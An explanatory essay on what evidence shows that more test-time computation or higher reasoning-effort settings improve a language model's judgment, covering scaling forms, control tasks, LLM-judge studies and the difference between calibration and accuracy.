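# What counts as evidence that extra computation improves a language model's judgment

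## What it means to say that extra computation improves judgment

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes computation, so a model that writes more before answering also computes more. Researchers use the term "test-time compute" for the computation a model uses when it answers, in addition to the computation used to train it. Several companies let users turn it up or down. Turning it up usually produces more text and sometimes a higher score, and people often describe the result as a model that thinks harder and judges better.

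That description assumes a lot, as this example shows. An argument claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true; so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", so the argument didn't start from plain facts. Asked whether the objection is good, a model at low effort might answer in two sentences that it is, because the moral claim is in the first premise. At high effort, the same model might reach the same verdict in eight paragraphs that look more careful, examining each premise and mentioning a known fallacy.

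It is also wrong, at least by the best standard available. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains philosophical positions, critiques of them, and expert ratings of those critiques. Three experts gave this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. The first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes; the moral content comes from the premise that all her beliefs are true. The two answers above are invented, but Cooper and colleagues print a real one much like the longer of them, in which Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, worked through the objection heading by heading and scored it 0.9. They attributed the mistake to the model not having thought very much, and found that worked examples in the prompt could make models reason more thoroughly and avoid some such mistakes. So more reasoning might well have helped here, but nobody could tell from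 the length of the text whether it had.

### Reasoning traces and effort settings

A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it writes before its answer. Current products hide much of it. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, customers pay for reasoning tokens as output but cannot see them. Google's *Gemini thinking* offers summaries of the trace on request.

Users control the amount of reasoning through a setting usually called reasoning effort. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" to "max", though some models lack some levels. The company recommends "medium" for work that involves planning, complex reasoning and judgment, but this is product advice, not a finding about judgment. *Effort*, Anthropic's documentation page for its Claude models, lists five levels and describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", meaning that the model still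 reasons about hard problems at low effort, but less than it would at higher levels. Because the setting controls the volume of reasoning on Claude Opus 5 but does not reliably shorten the visible reply, according to the same page, a long reply is poor evidence of long reasoning.

Much of the older research set explicit token budgets instead. Anthropic and Google have both deprecated that control, according to *Reasoning*, a page in the manual for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. For older models that accept only budgets, Inspect converts "low" to 4,096 tokens and "high" to 16,000.

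### One longer trace or many attempts

Extra computation comes in two basic forms, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) distinguishes by whether later work depends on earlier work. In sequential scaling, the model extends one trace, and each step can build on or correct the steps before it. Experimenters can make the model continue by blocking the marker that ends its reasoning and appending the word "Wait". In parallel scaling, the model makes several independent attempts, and a rule picks one answer, such as the most common.

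The two forms can fail in different places. For parallel attempts, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, split final accuracy into a product:

P(final answer correct) = P(at least one candidate correct) × P(picking a correct one, given that one exists)

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time. If four attempts were independent, at least one would be right with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. But if the selection rule picks out a right candidate only half the time when there is one, final accuracy is 38%, a gain of only 8 percentage points for four times the computation. Problems the model rarely solves need many more attempts. For an even chance of one correct candidate, the model needs 69 attempts at a 1% success rate and 693 at 0.1%. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026)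 describes this plateau, where each new problem often takes exponentially more computation to solve once the easy ones are gone.

Sequential work can lower accuracy, because a model that reconsiders a correct answer can replace it with a wrong one. Yang and colleagues write the change in accuracy from revision as (1 − p)r − pd, where p is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and d is the share of right answers that it ruins. As p rises, revision has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right answers to ruin. A model that starts at 80% accuracy, repairs 30% of its wrong answers and ruins 10% of its right ones ends two percentage points lower.

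Choosing the best of several attempts is especially hard when the task calls for judgment. A majority vote needs answers that a program can count, and testing needs code that can be run, so neither method works on eight paragraphs about Aunt Dahlia. Amanda Bertsch, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, discussed the problem in Scientific American's *Do Chatbots Just Need More Time to ‘Think’?*, published when the first commercial reasoning models were new. She said the programs that check or rank candidate answers depend on a knowable correct answer, or at least an objective basis for comparing two options. Without either, choosing the best attempt takes the same judgment that the extra attempts were supposed to supply.

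### What judgment is

Judgment here means weighing considerations to reach an answer that no formal procedure settles. Assessing Aunt Dahlia's argument takes judgment when someone has to decide whether "all her beliefs are true" is a disguised moral claim, and how much of the argument still holds if it is. Checking whether the conclusion follows from the premises is a formal task, since a logician can do it by rule, and naming the philosopher who made the gap between "is" and "ought" famous is recall. Fluency and persuasiveness are also distinct from judgment. Claude Opus 4's verdict read smoothly and could easily persuade a reader.

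Real tasks mix working out facts with weighing considerations. If a model judges badly because it lacks a fact, extra computation that helps it work out that fact will improve its verdict without changing how it weighs considerations.

Some questions of judgment eventually get an answer. An election forecast, for example, can be checked against the result. Cooper and colleagues use the term "conceptual question" for one that has no realistically accessible answer and no accepted method for finding one, but on which people can still make progress by argument. Most of ethics is in this category. Evidence about judgment is much easier to get from forecasts than from ethics, and how far the evidence from forecasts applies to ethics is an open question.

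### Five claims of rising strength

"Extra computation helped" can mean at least five things. Each row below asserts more than the row above it and needs a further premise.

| Name | What it asserts | Premise it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Output claim | The setting changed what the model produced | The setting took effect, and the change exceeds the variation between two runs at the same setting |
| Score claim | The setting raised a score | The rise exceeds chance, and both conditions treat unfinished answers alike |
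| Correctness claim | The higher score reflects more correct answers | The score follows a target fixed independently of the answer |
| Reasoning claim | The gain came from the reasoning | The same length or computation without that reasoning does not produce the same gain |
| Judgment claim | The gain extends to judgment beyond the tasks tested | The tested tasks call on judgment, and gains on them carry over |

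A study that supports only the output claim has made an elicitation observation, meaning that a prompt, setting or budget changed the output. Even this observation can be mistaken, because the requested setting may not control how much the model reasons. The UK AISI manual notes that DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-pro currently runs low-effort requests at high effort, and that Mistral's models accept only "high" and "none", so Inspect converts everything from "minimal" to "max" into "high". Comparing low with high on either would compare a condition with itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models treat the setting as a ceiling and may use no reasoning tokens on a prompt that looks easy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) requested reasoning budgets in the prompt and found only a modest correlation between requested and actual length. They plotted accuracy against the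 tokens the models actually used, which is safer than plotting it against the requested budget.

The claim that extra computation raises a score fails most often because the numbers are small. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 of 60 mathematics problems with one attempt and 47 with two attempts and a vote. Ties go to the earlier attempt, so a vote between two readable answers can never improve on the first. The extra correct answer came from chance or from a first attempt that left no readable answer, though it would be true in either case to report that the score rose.

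For the correctness claim, the score has to follow a target: an answer key, a resolved event, blind expert ratings, something that does not depend on the answer under test. Having a target is not quite enough, because a model may reach it by a shortcut. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong, while critiques written by models are disproportionately weak. A model that simply preferred long critiques in a human style could agree with the experts fairly often without following a single argument. (Whether a model's stated confidence matches its record of being right, its calibration, is a further matter.)

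A higher score after extra computation might come from the reasoning, from longer output scoring higher whatever it contains, or from the computation alone, which researchers test with meaningless filler tokens. Another test compares two ways of spending the same number of tokens, and the results so far differ. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that, with a fixed budget of 16,000 tokens, several parallel traces gave about 22% higher accuracy than one trace that the experimenters kept prompting the model to continue. A gain from one long trace may therefore be no larger than several short ones would have produced. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports the reverse for tasks that require a model to carry out a long series of steps. On these tasks, Gemma 3 12B did only slightly better with a vote among answers given without reasoning than with one such answer, and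 much worse than when it used the same number of tokens for a chain of thought. Both papers are probably right about their own tasks, because a vote helps little when each step needs the result of the previous one.

Someone who only wants better answers could reasonably ignore whether reasoning produced them, since a correct answer is just as useful when it comes from a vote. The cause matters when the improvement has to carry over to other tasks. Voting should help on tasks whose answers can be counted, but probably not beyond them, while working through considerations might help with questions that can't be put to a vote.

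People tend to assume the remaining claim, about judgment, without stating it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. Inferring a capability from a result requires what psychologists have long called construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. One part of construct validity is content validity, which is whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of that phenomenon. A set of competition mathematics problems, however hard, has little content validity for judgment.

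Some direct evidence suggests that gains in mathematics and code do not automatically carry over to conceptual questions. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, or of settings of one model, with and without reasoning, on how well each ranked critiques against an expert's ratings. Reasoning did better in six pairs, worse in three and equally well in one, but most of the differences were well within the uncertainty. Their best guess is that developers train reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that this training does not generalize to conceptual questions. The reasoning models in those pairs all date from 2025, so later ones may behave differently. Reasoning models improved rapidly at mathematics and code over the same period, but these results give little support for inferring better philosophical judgment from that progress.

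### Claim gates

An experimenter can check each premise in the table. "Claim gate" is a working term for a premise rewritten as a condition that the results must meet before anyone makes the stronger claim. The condition must be fixed before the results come in. For example, the premise that the setting took effect might become the condition that, on the same questions, the median number of reasoning tokens at high effort is at least twice that at low effort. Another gate might require improvement on a control task that ought to benefit from extra computation. The experimenter chooses and defends the numbers. Fixing them early matters because almost any result will satisfy some condition picked afterwards.

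The idea has a precedent in psychological testing. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) traces an "inferential account" of validity to Samuel Messick in 1989 and later to Michael Kane. On their view, validity lies in the evidence and assumptions that link a measurement to its interpretation and use, so the same score can support one interpretation and not another. Similarly, a failed gate leaves the stronger claim unsupported but doesn't show that it is false, and it doesn't affect the weaker claims.

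The same conditions apply to a claim that extra computation does not help, because that is also an interpretation of a score. The setting must have taken effect, the model must have had room to finish, and the sample must have been large enough to reveal a benefit worth having. If deepseek-v4-pro scores the same at "low" and "high", that is not evidence about reasoning.

It is easy to overlook whether a model has enough tokens to finish its response. In *Gemini thinking*, Google warns that a model that reaches its output limit while reasoning returns a truncated or empty answer, and OpenAI suggests initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used the critiques of Cooper and colleagues with a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. Almost all responses from the Gemma models fit within that limit, but most of those from Qwen3.8-27B were cut off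 mid-reasoning, so the experimenters reran that model with 4,096 tokens on a smaller set of critiques. Scoring the truncated responses would have made Qwen look like a poor judge for reasons unrelated to its judgment.

Yang and colleagues show that such a detail can determine whether extra computation appears to help or harm. Five models each attempted 100 programming problems once and solved 419 of 500 in total. When each model instead wrote three candidate programs, read them and chose one, the count fell to 376, a loss of 8.6 percentage points. In many cases, however, the choosing step had returned no usable choice, and the benchmark counted an empty submission as a failure. Keeping the first available program in those cases raised the count to 437, a gain of 3.6 points over a single attempt, with the same candidates and the same amount of computation.

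Longer reasoning does sometimes make models less accurate. Gema and colleagues told models that they had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits they had. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning traces grew longer. Gema and colleagues designed the task to bring out failures of this kind, and the models they tested stayed accurate with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic benchmarks. A critic who concluded from the fruit task that longer reasoning worsens models' judgment would be assuming, without checking, that the result carries over to other tasks, as would an enthusiast who concluded from a mathematics competition that longer reasoning improves it.

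## Mathematics and logic as control tasks

When a model scores the same on questions of judgment at low and high effort, the extra computation may not have helped, or the model may not have done any, as with deepseek-v4-pro. You can't tell which from the judgment scores alone. Laboratories solve the same problem with a positive control, a sample known to contain what the test should detect. When a patient's virus test comes back negative, the technician also tests a sample that certainly contains the virus. If that sample comes back negative too, the test failed and the patient's result is uninformative.

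Formal tasks, usually in mathematics or logic, are the obvious positive control for extra computation. The same model attempts them at the same settings as the judgment questions. If its scores on the formal tasks rise with effort, extra computation evidently can help that model, and a flat judgment score becomes worth interpreting.

### Which formal tasks respond

The evidence for using mathematics as a control task predates effort settings. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) collected published comparisons between models that answered directly and models that reasoned in writing first, then added a new comparison of 14 models on 20 datasets. Written reasoning produced large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, accuracy was almost the same with or without it unless the question or the response contained an equals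 sign. When a mixed exam is used to measure judgment, a gain in the overall score may therefore come entirely from the arithmetic questions.

In 2024, people usually got a model to reason by asking it to. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and experimenters now mostly vary computation with a switch or an effort setting. The finding about mathematics has held up fairly well. *e1* (2025) trained models to follow an effort value in the prompt, and at higher effort they used more tokens and were more accurate across mathematics datasets of varying difficulty. Later results fit less well with the finding that little else benefits. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave models short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, such as who received a certain engineering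 award in 2010. GPT-5 answered 20.1% correctly with minimal reasoning and 41.4% at low effort.

Extra computation does not improve every model's performance on mathematics, however. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), models graded 200 written proofs. When Gemini 3.1 Pro went from its default setting to high, its reasoning grew from about 2,400 tokens to about 10,400, but its agreement with the reference grades stayed at 84.0%. In a separate sample, GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest. In *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning from images, OpenAI's Sol improved from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high, while Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0% on the same 200 questions. A control therefore has to work for the model under test, because a gain by Sol does not show whether Gemini's setting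 was useful.

The control task also has to be hard enough for the model to need extra tokens. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that, on arithmetic, both models it tested wrote reasoning traces of about the same length at low effort as at high. Its explanation is that the effort setting acts as an upper limit, and that training largely determines how many tokens a model spends below that limit. Simple sums are therefore a poor control, and so are problems that the model fails at any effort.

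A total can also stay nearly flat while many individual results change. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at high effort and at the next level up. At the higher level, the model solved five tasks it had previously failed but failed eight it had previously solved, so the total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. Thirteen outcomes had changed, although some would probably have changed between two runs at the same level. Gemini's score on the proofs likewise stayed at 84.0% because ten reversed verdicts cancelled out. Comparing results question by question, with a repeat run at one setting for reference, shows whether changing the setting had an effect that doesn't appear in the total.

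### What each combination of results supports

With a formal score and a judgment score, each of which may rise or stay flat, there are four possible results.

If mathematics and logic scores rise while judgment scores stay flat, the extra-computation setting worked for this model, but any effect on these judgment questions was too small for the test to detect. A flat judgment score is informative only in this case. Even then, it doesn't show that the model's judgment cannot benefit from computation, because the test may have been insensitive or the setting may have been a poor way to get the model to deliberate.

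If the control and judgment scores both rise, the experimenter can claim that extra computation raised the judgment score. The control result adds little support for this claim, because the judgment gain already shows that the setting took effect. It is more useful as a reason to suspect that the gain came from judgment questions that contain calculations or deductions, as the MMLU questions with equals signs did. The experimenter can check whether the gain remains without such questions.

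If neither score rises, we can't conclude anything about judgment. The provider may treat the two settings as one, the control may have been too easy, or the model may not benefit from more tokens on any of these tasks. Token counts help narrow down the explanation. Equal counts mean that changing the setting produced no extra reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fourfold increase on the proofs means that the change produced much more reasoning, but there is no sign that the extra tokens were useful. In both cases, the statement "More reasoning did not improve the model's judgment" would be literally true but would mislead almost any reader.

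Judgment scores may also rise while formal scores stay flat. The flat scores do not cancel the gain, because a positive control is meant to help interpret null results. Often the model will have had little room to improve, as when it already gets 99% of school mathematics right. If the formal problems were hard and the model still made no progress on them, the judgment gain is more puzzling, and the scoring deserves a close look. For example, the evaluator may have favored longer answers.

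### Comparing the two gains

Suppose that, from low to high effort, formal accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and judgment accuracy rises from 62% to 63%. The simplest way to compare the gains is to subtract the judgment gain from the formal gain, which gives (75 − 60) − (63 − 62) = 14 percentage points.

Percentage points treat a rise from 50% to 55% as equal to a rise from 90% to 95%, although the latter halves the number of errors. Statisticians often use log-odds instead. For an accuracy p, the odds of a right answer are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The gains are then:

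- Formal: ln(0.75/0.25) − ln(0.60/0.40) = 1.099 − 0.405 = 0.693
- Judgment: ln(0.63/0.37) − ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.532 − 0.490 = 0.043

The difference in log-odds is 0.65. Extra computation doubled the odds of a right answer on the formal task and raised them by about 4% on the judgment task. The formal task gained more in both percentage points and log-odds, but the two scales can give different results. If judgment accuracy had risen from 90% to 95%, its gain would have been 10 percentage points smaller than the formal gain but slightly larger in log-odds (0.747 against 0.693). When the result depends on the scale, the experiment has not shown that either kind of task benefits more.

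Even when the scales agree, mathematics can show a larger gain although extra computation helps judgment just as much. This can happen when the highest achievable score on the judgment questions is well below 100%. Suppose that 36 of 100 judgment questions depend on facts that the model does not know and cannot work out, so it can answer at most 64 correctly. If extra computation raises its score from 62 to 63, it has corrected one of the two errors it could fix, or half. On 100 formal questions, it corrects 15 of 40 errors, or 37.5%.

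Unequal difficulty can have the same effect, even when no facts are missing. Suppose that extra computation helps only on borderline questions, where it raises the success rate from 50% to 80%. A formal test with 35 easy questions, 50 borderline ones and 15 that are too hard at either setting yields 60 right answers at low effort and 75 at high. A judgment test with 60 easy questions, 4 borderline ones and 36 that are too hard yields 62 at low effort and about 63 at high. Borderline questions benefited equally on both tests, but the judgment test contained very few of them. Matching the tests on their low-effort scores would not have prevented this, because those scores were already only two points apart. A better precaution is to run each question several times at low effort, then compare the gains only on the borderline questions, which the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

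Scoring errors also shrink measured gains. Suppose each judgment question has two possible answers and the answer key is wrong, at random, on 30% of them. A model that is right 80% of the time will agree with the key on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the questions. If extra computation doubles its odds of being right, as on the formal task, its true accuracy rises to 89% but its expected score rises only to 65.6%. On a 200-question test, a score of 63% would be about five questions short of that, which chance could easily explain. But scoring errors alone could not explain a gain of 15 points shrinking to one, because the key would have to be wrong on about 47% of the questions, and even a perfect model could then expect to score only 53%.

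### Studies that contain their own control

Some of the most useful published data comes from research on models as judges. Developers often have a language model choose the better of two responses to a prompt, and researchers measure how often its choice matches a label. The word "judge" is slightly misleading because some of these choices are formal tasks, such as picking the correct one of two mathematical solutions. Picking the better reply to a delicate request usually does call for judgment. If a benchmark includes both kinds of pairs, researchers can use the formal ones as a control.

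Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models from Alibaba, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Each can answer with reasoning on or off. The models judged pairs of responses from RewardBench, a public benchmark with four categories. They judged every pair in both orders so that a preference for the first position could not distort the result. The largest model's gains from reasoning, calculated from the published accuracies, are as follows.

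| Category | Accuracy, off → on | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Computation, on relative to off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 77.1% → 96.1% | 19.0 | 1.99 | 2.45× |
| Chat Hard (subtle comparisons) | 60.1% → 78.8% | 18.7 | 0.90 | 1.87× |
| Safety | 84.2% → 87.7% | 3.5 | 0.29 | 1.50× |
| Chat | 95.1% → 96.1% | 1.0 | 0.23 | 1.47× |

Jayarao and colleagues summarize these results as an advantage of about 10 points for reasoning, but none of the four categories showed a gain close to that average. They also write that Chat Hard consistently shows the largest gap, but in their figures it does not have the largest gap for any of the three models. The 4-billion-parameter model gained about as many points on Chat Hard as on mathematics and code, but less than half as much in log-odds. The gain on Chat Hard is still large on either scale, and it is the best evidence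 in the study that reasoning helps with more than formal checking. The small gain on Chat is weak evidence because the model began at 95%.

The 1.7-billion-parameter model comes closest to improving on formal tasks without improving in judgment. Reasoning raised its accuracy on mathematics and code from 65.8% to 86.9%, but its accuracy on Safety barely changed, from 71.6% to 71.7%. The model could score higher on Safety. It reached 84.5% with reasoning off and a rubric in the prompt (a written checklist of what makes a good or bad reply), so the labels were consistent enough to reveal an improvement. But the rubric supplied the standard to apply, and a model that does not know the standard may be unable to find it by thinking longer. Reasoning may therefore have been unable to correct some of the Safety errors, just as it could not answer the questions in the worked example that depended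 on unknown facts.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, made the same comparison with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three judging benchmarks. Mathematics and code again showed the largest gains relative to the extra computation, while safety and knowledge improved little and sometimes got worse. In the individual cases they read, reasoning helped where the judge had to check intermediate steps, made no difference where the better response was obvious, and did harm where the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. This explanation is plausible but comes from selected examples. The harm is worth watching for in ethical questions, where almost anything can seem relevant. Both studies used small models from one family, with overlapping data, and larger models may behave differently.

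Zhao and colleagues included a different sort of control in their study of factual knowledge. They gave 14 reasoning models, without access to search, 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric and 824 from FRAMES, whose questions require combining facts (for example, which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died). OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times more reasoning tokens at high effort than at low, but its accuracy was almost unchanged on all three sets. Claude Sonnet 4 nearly tripled its reasoning and gained less than two points. Gemini 2.5 did improve, mostly because its smallest budgets had cut its reasoning short.

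The token counts show that the settings took effect, but not that the extra tokens could improve performance on any task. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini 200 difficult research questions with and without a search tool. With search, more computation raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without search, accuracy did not change even though the model wrote nearly 20 times more reasoning tokens. Both conditions used the same questions, so unequal difficulty cannot explain the difference, which is an advantage over a mathematics test. However, a model with a search tool can spend extra computation on more searches, so the gain may come from finding more evidence rather than thinking harder about it. The control also covers only one of the 14 models.

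Their comparison of reasoning on and off contains another positive control, this one outside mathematics, though they do not present it as a control. For Qwen3-8B, switching reasoning on doubled accuracy on FRAMES, from 8.3% to 17.0%, and left accuracy on SimpleQA at about 4%. The larger Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern. Switching reasoning on clearly had an effect, but it helped only on FRAMES, where the model had to combine facts, and not on SimpleQA, where it had to recall a single obscure one.

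Zhao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the flat results. A procedure that only queries a fixed model cannot produce more information about a fact than the model already contains. They prove that, however many tokens the procedure uses, I(answer; output) ≤ I(answer; model), where I is the amount of information one thing carries about another. If a model has no information about which of 365 days is someone's birthday, their bound implies an error rate of at least 88%, however much computation it uses (blind guessing does even worse). The argument is sound for arbitrary facts, but it gives little reason to expect flat results on judgment. In a question like the one about Aunt Dahlia's argument, the prompt contains all the premises, and the difficulty is seeing what they imply. Obscure facts are a good control of the opposite kind. Scores on them should not rise with computation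 alone, and a rise would suggest that the scoring rewards something other than knowledge of the facts.

### Borrowed controls and missing ones

Other studies take their control from earlier literature. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on three benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe, want or feel. In HiToM's stories, people move an object between containers and leave the room. The model is then asked where the object is, or where one person thinks another thinks it is, through up to four levels of belief. ToMATO uses conversations between characters, and ToMBench covers a broad range of mental states. In every pairing of a reasoning model with a non-reasoning model from the same family, the reasoning model scored higher on ToMBench and lower on ToMATO. Results on HiToM were mixed. Raising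 the effort setting of OpenAI's o3 from its lowest level to its highest reduced its accuracy on HiToM from 83.8% to 69.3%, but made little difference on the other two benchmarks.

They conclude that reasoning effort aids formal reasoning but impairs theory of mind. The study has no mathematics test, and for the claim about formal reasoning they cite earlier work in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, beat DeepSeek-V3 at mathematics and code. That work compared two models, neither of them o3, rather than two levels of effort in one model. The 14.5-point drop on HiToM is large enough to show, without a positive control, that the setting affected o3. But a drop in accuracy cannot show that the setting is capable of helping, so the flat results on ToMATO and ToMBench still need a positive control.

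The harm appeared on HiToM, which is arguably the most formal of the three benchmarks, since a short program could keep track of who saw which move and work out the answer. This is hard to reconcile with Gong and colleagues' suggestion that long reasoning fails in theory of mind because there are no intermediate steps to check, as such steps are easiest to find in HiToM. Some of the harm may come from the test conditions. The researchers capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever they could, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where such a cap would cut off an answer. Removing the multiple-choice options raised DeepSeek-R1's score on HiToM from 54.9% to 69.1%, about as much as o3 lost through higher effort. The study is reasonable evidence that more effort can lower scores on a belief-tracking test, but weak evidence of a general divide between formal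 and social reasoning.

*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona, 2025) is a harder case because it seems directly relevant to judgment but never varies computation. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona tested whether reasoning models can handle scientific argument, using seven tasks from research papers, peer reviews and grant proposals. In one task, a model reads a sentence from an author's reply to a reviewer and decides whether the author is agreeing, disputing or doing neither. OpenAI's o3 got 49.5% right, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 32.5%, about the same as guessing. They conclude that strong general reasoning does not transfer to scientific argumentation.

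This experiment does not show that extra computation improves formal reasoning but not judgment, even though o3 is well known for being good at mathematics. It ran each model in only one condition, so we can't tell how extra reasoning changed o3's score of 49.5%. With less reasoning, o3 might have scored 35% or 60%. The experiment compared o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with three Llama models from Meta, which differ from them in size, training data and much else. o3 was more accurate than every Llama model on all four tasks that involve recognizing parts of an argument, but for the same reasons, this does not show that extra computation helps with argument. At detecting claims, for example, o3 reached 96.0%, against 72.5% for the best Llama model.

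The paper also includes an experiment on reasoning traces, but it varies the training data rather than the amount of computation a model uses to answer. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona trained one version of a small Llama model on examples with written reasoning and another on examples without it. The first detected claims with 93.5% accuracy, the second with 48.3%. Running o3 at low, medium and high effort on the same tasks, together with a set of mathematics problems of suitable difficulty, would have tested the effect of extra computation directly.

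### Does a formal gain show that the setting worked for judgment?

One objection to using formal tasks as controls is that they may not depend on the same process as judgment. In the virus test, the known sample and the patient's sample go through the same chemical reaction, so success with one is good evidence that the reaction would have worked with the other. Nobody has shown that a language model uses the same process to solve equations and weigh moral considerations. Developers train reasoning largely on mathematics and code, so high effort might extend a routine that is good for proofs and produce nothing comparable for ethical questions. In that case, a gain on formal tasks shows only that the setting worked for those tasks, and flat judgment scores may still mean that it elicited no comparable reasoning on the judgment tasks.

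The objection is right about what a formal gain proves, and the judging studies suggest that the worry is justified. When Jayarao and colleagues switched reasoning on in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, computation increased by a factor of 2.89 on mathematics and code but only 1.34 on Safety. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the four categories fall in the same order whether ranked by extra computation or by gain in log-odds. Four categories are too few to prove much, and harder pairs may both require more tokens and benefit more from reasoning. But Zhang and colleagues found a similar imbalance, with reasoning multiplying token use by 11.2 on a general-purpose dataset and by only 3.4 on a dataset of safety examples. Some of the contrast between formal and other gains may therefore reflect how much extra reasoning the models did.

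An experimenter can address this part of the objection by counting reasoning tokens on the judgment questions. If the count did not increase, the gain on formal problems is irrelevant, and the flat result on judgment is not evidence about whether extra computation helps. If the count increased as much as it did on the formal problems, a lack of extra reasoning no longer explains the flat result well, although the extra tokens may still have been useless repetition.

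The experimenter can also use a control closer to the judgment task. For philosophical arguments, this could mean adding questions about the same texts that have checkable answers, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises or which premise a critic is attacking. If extra computation improves those answers but leaves the model's assessments of the whole arguments unchanged, then the model read the texts more carefully without judging them better. This result would be far more informative than a gain on competition mathematics. But strong models may already answer such questions almost perfectly, so the experimenter would have to write hard ones.

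How much the objection matters depends on the claim. Someone deciding whether to pay for high effort on ethical questions only needs to know how the setting affects answers to those questions. If token use rose and a sensitive test found no benefit, the reason matters less. The claim that reasoning does not improve a model's judgment is much broader, because an effort setting is only one way to get a model to reason. Cooper and colleagues avoided some of the mistakes in their dataset by putting worked examples in the prompt, and such examples might help even a model that gains nothing from a higher setting.

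## Measuring success by correctness rather than confidence

Comparing gains across tasks assumes that a higher score means more correct answers. Whether this is true depends on what the answers are scored against. Answer keys, resolved events and expert consensus do not change with the wording of an answer, but some are more independent of the model than others.

### How independent a target is

When answers are scored against a key written in advance, a persuasive wrong answer still counts as wrong. But many keys are public, and a model may have been trained on the questions and answers, so a correct answer may show only that the model memorized the key.

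The most independent check on a model's answer is the outcome of a real event, provided that the outcome came after the model's training data ended. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, took 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events. All of them resolved after October 1, 2025, the latest training cutoff among the five models he tested, so no model could have memorized an outcome. Giving models news can still reveal the outcome to them. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, supplied articles published before each question was written, but found that their search tool sometimes returned later ones that effectively contained the answer. Outcomes also depend partly on chance. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain may have judged well even if the day stays dry, so it takes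 hundreds of events to tell good forecasters from lucky ones.

Expert consensus is the weakest of the three, because experts can be wrong together and the model has often learned from what they published. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested models on 300 sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The scientists who write these reports mark many statements as having low, medium, high or very high confidence, and the models had to guess the missing mark. Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning, but the reports print each mark directly after its sentence, so a search may have found the answer. The models could also guess from a sentence's wording. A short program by OpenAI's o3 that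 relied on words such as "suggest" and "very likely" scored 40.7%, better than three educated non-experts (36.2%).

### Accuracy, confidence, calibration and agreement

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the target. A model's stated confidence is the probability it gives that its answer is right. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy over many answers. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Agreement is the share of repeated runs that produce the same answer. Confidence and agreement are easier to measure than accuracy because neither requires a target, so a rise in either may be reported as an improvement even when accuracy hasn't increased.

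People can become much more confident in their judgments without becoming much more accurate, as the psychologist Stuart Oskamp found in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965). He gave 32 judges, including eight clinical psychologists, a young man's case history in four installments. After each one, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and estimated their chance of being right. Between the first installment and the last, their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%. Blind guessing would have given 20%. Anyone who had measured only confidence would have concluded that the extra material helped a great deal. The experiment isn't an exact parallel to reasoning effort, because Oskamp varied how much the judges read, not how long they thought.

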